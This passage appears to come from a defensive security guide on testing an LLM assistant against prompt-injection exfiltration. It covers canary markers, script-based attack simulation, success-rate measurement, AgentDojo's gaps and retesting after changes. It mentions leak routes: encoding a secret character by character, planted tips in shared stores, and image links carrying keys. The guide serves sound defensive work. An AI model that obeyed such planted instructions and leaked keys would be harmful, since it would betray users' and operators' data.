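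A plain text search will miss a marker that the assistant encodes or sends out one character at a time, as in Radware's attack on ChatGPT. A more sensitive test runs the same job twice with different markers and compares everything an outsider could see, including the number and order of web requests. If a control fully blocks the leak, changing the marker shouldn't change any of this. LLMs often behave a little differently on identical runs, so the tester needs to repeat each version many times and look for a consistent difference between them.

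Controls outside the model should hold even if an attacker writes every word of the model's output. A team can test this by taking Brauchler's exercise literally and replacing the model with a short script that always follows the planted instructions. For R1, the script writes a link containing the fake key, and the application should refuse to show it. If the application shows the link even once, there is a bug. Because the script always attempts the attack, the test can't pass just because a model happened to ignore the planted text.

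Controls that depend on a model or a person need a measured attack success rate instead. If none of 300 independent attempts gets through, the true rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of three used earlier. The AI Exchange recommends recording the model version, configuration and attacks with each result, because a test shows how the system behaved under those conditions and doesn't prove that it is secure.

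Ready-made attack suites save a lot of work here. The 97 tasks and 629 attacks in AgentDojo are useful for checking whether a new version of the assistant is worse than the last one, and whether a defence stops it from doing its job. But the suite leaves out much of this register:

- Its planted instructions are in material that the agent reads during the task, so it doesn't test whether a tip in a large commons would rank high enough to be retrieved.
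- Each task is a single session for a single user, so the suite can't test whether a stored tip affects a colleague later (R4) or whether notes reach another tenant (R7).
- It judges what the agent does with its tools, so a chat window that loads an image with the key in its address could go unnoticed.
- It has no equivalent of the published lesson (R3), since every security test has an attacker.

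A fixed set of attacks also can't adapt to a new defence the way the attackers did in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. A team should therefore add its own attacks and have people try to get past the controls. In May, MITRE (2026) described playbooks for rehearsing prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, with code that lets the tester swap in different models. It planned to release the code publicly.

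### Changes that reopen the model

A threat model describes the system as it was on a particular date. The AI Exchange warns that changing a model, prompt, source, tool, policy or threshold can invalidate earlier evidence, and recommends versioning them together and retesting after each change.

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| New source | Record who can write to it, who may read it and who vouches for it, then add its paths |
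| New exit | Find out who can observe it, then pair it with every combination of untrusted and private sources |
| New tool | Treat it as a source and an exit until someone has shown that it is only one of them |
| New model or standing instructions | Repeat the tests that measure success rates |
| New audience for an existing exit | Reconsider every path that the old audience ruled out |

A small product decision can add many paths. With stored notes included, the example assistant has 4 untrusted sources, 2 private stores and 5 exits, which give 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 candidate paths. If the company adds a tool that reads and sends the user's email, the number rises to 5 × 3 × 6 = 90, because the mailbox contains both strangers' messages and private ones, and sending email is a new exit. Most of the new paths may be easy to rule out, but someone has to check them before the tool goes live.

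Some of the most important changes happen without a software release. Firm A's support manager could reopen the E4 paths by letting customers see ticket replies, and a permitted domain can expire, as one of Salesforce's did. Firm A should give entries like these a review date and check the list of permitted domains at least as often as the domains come up for renewal.
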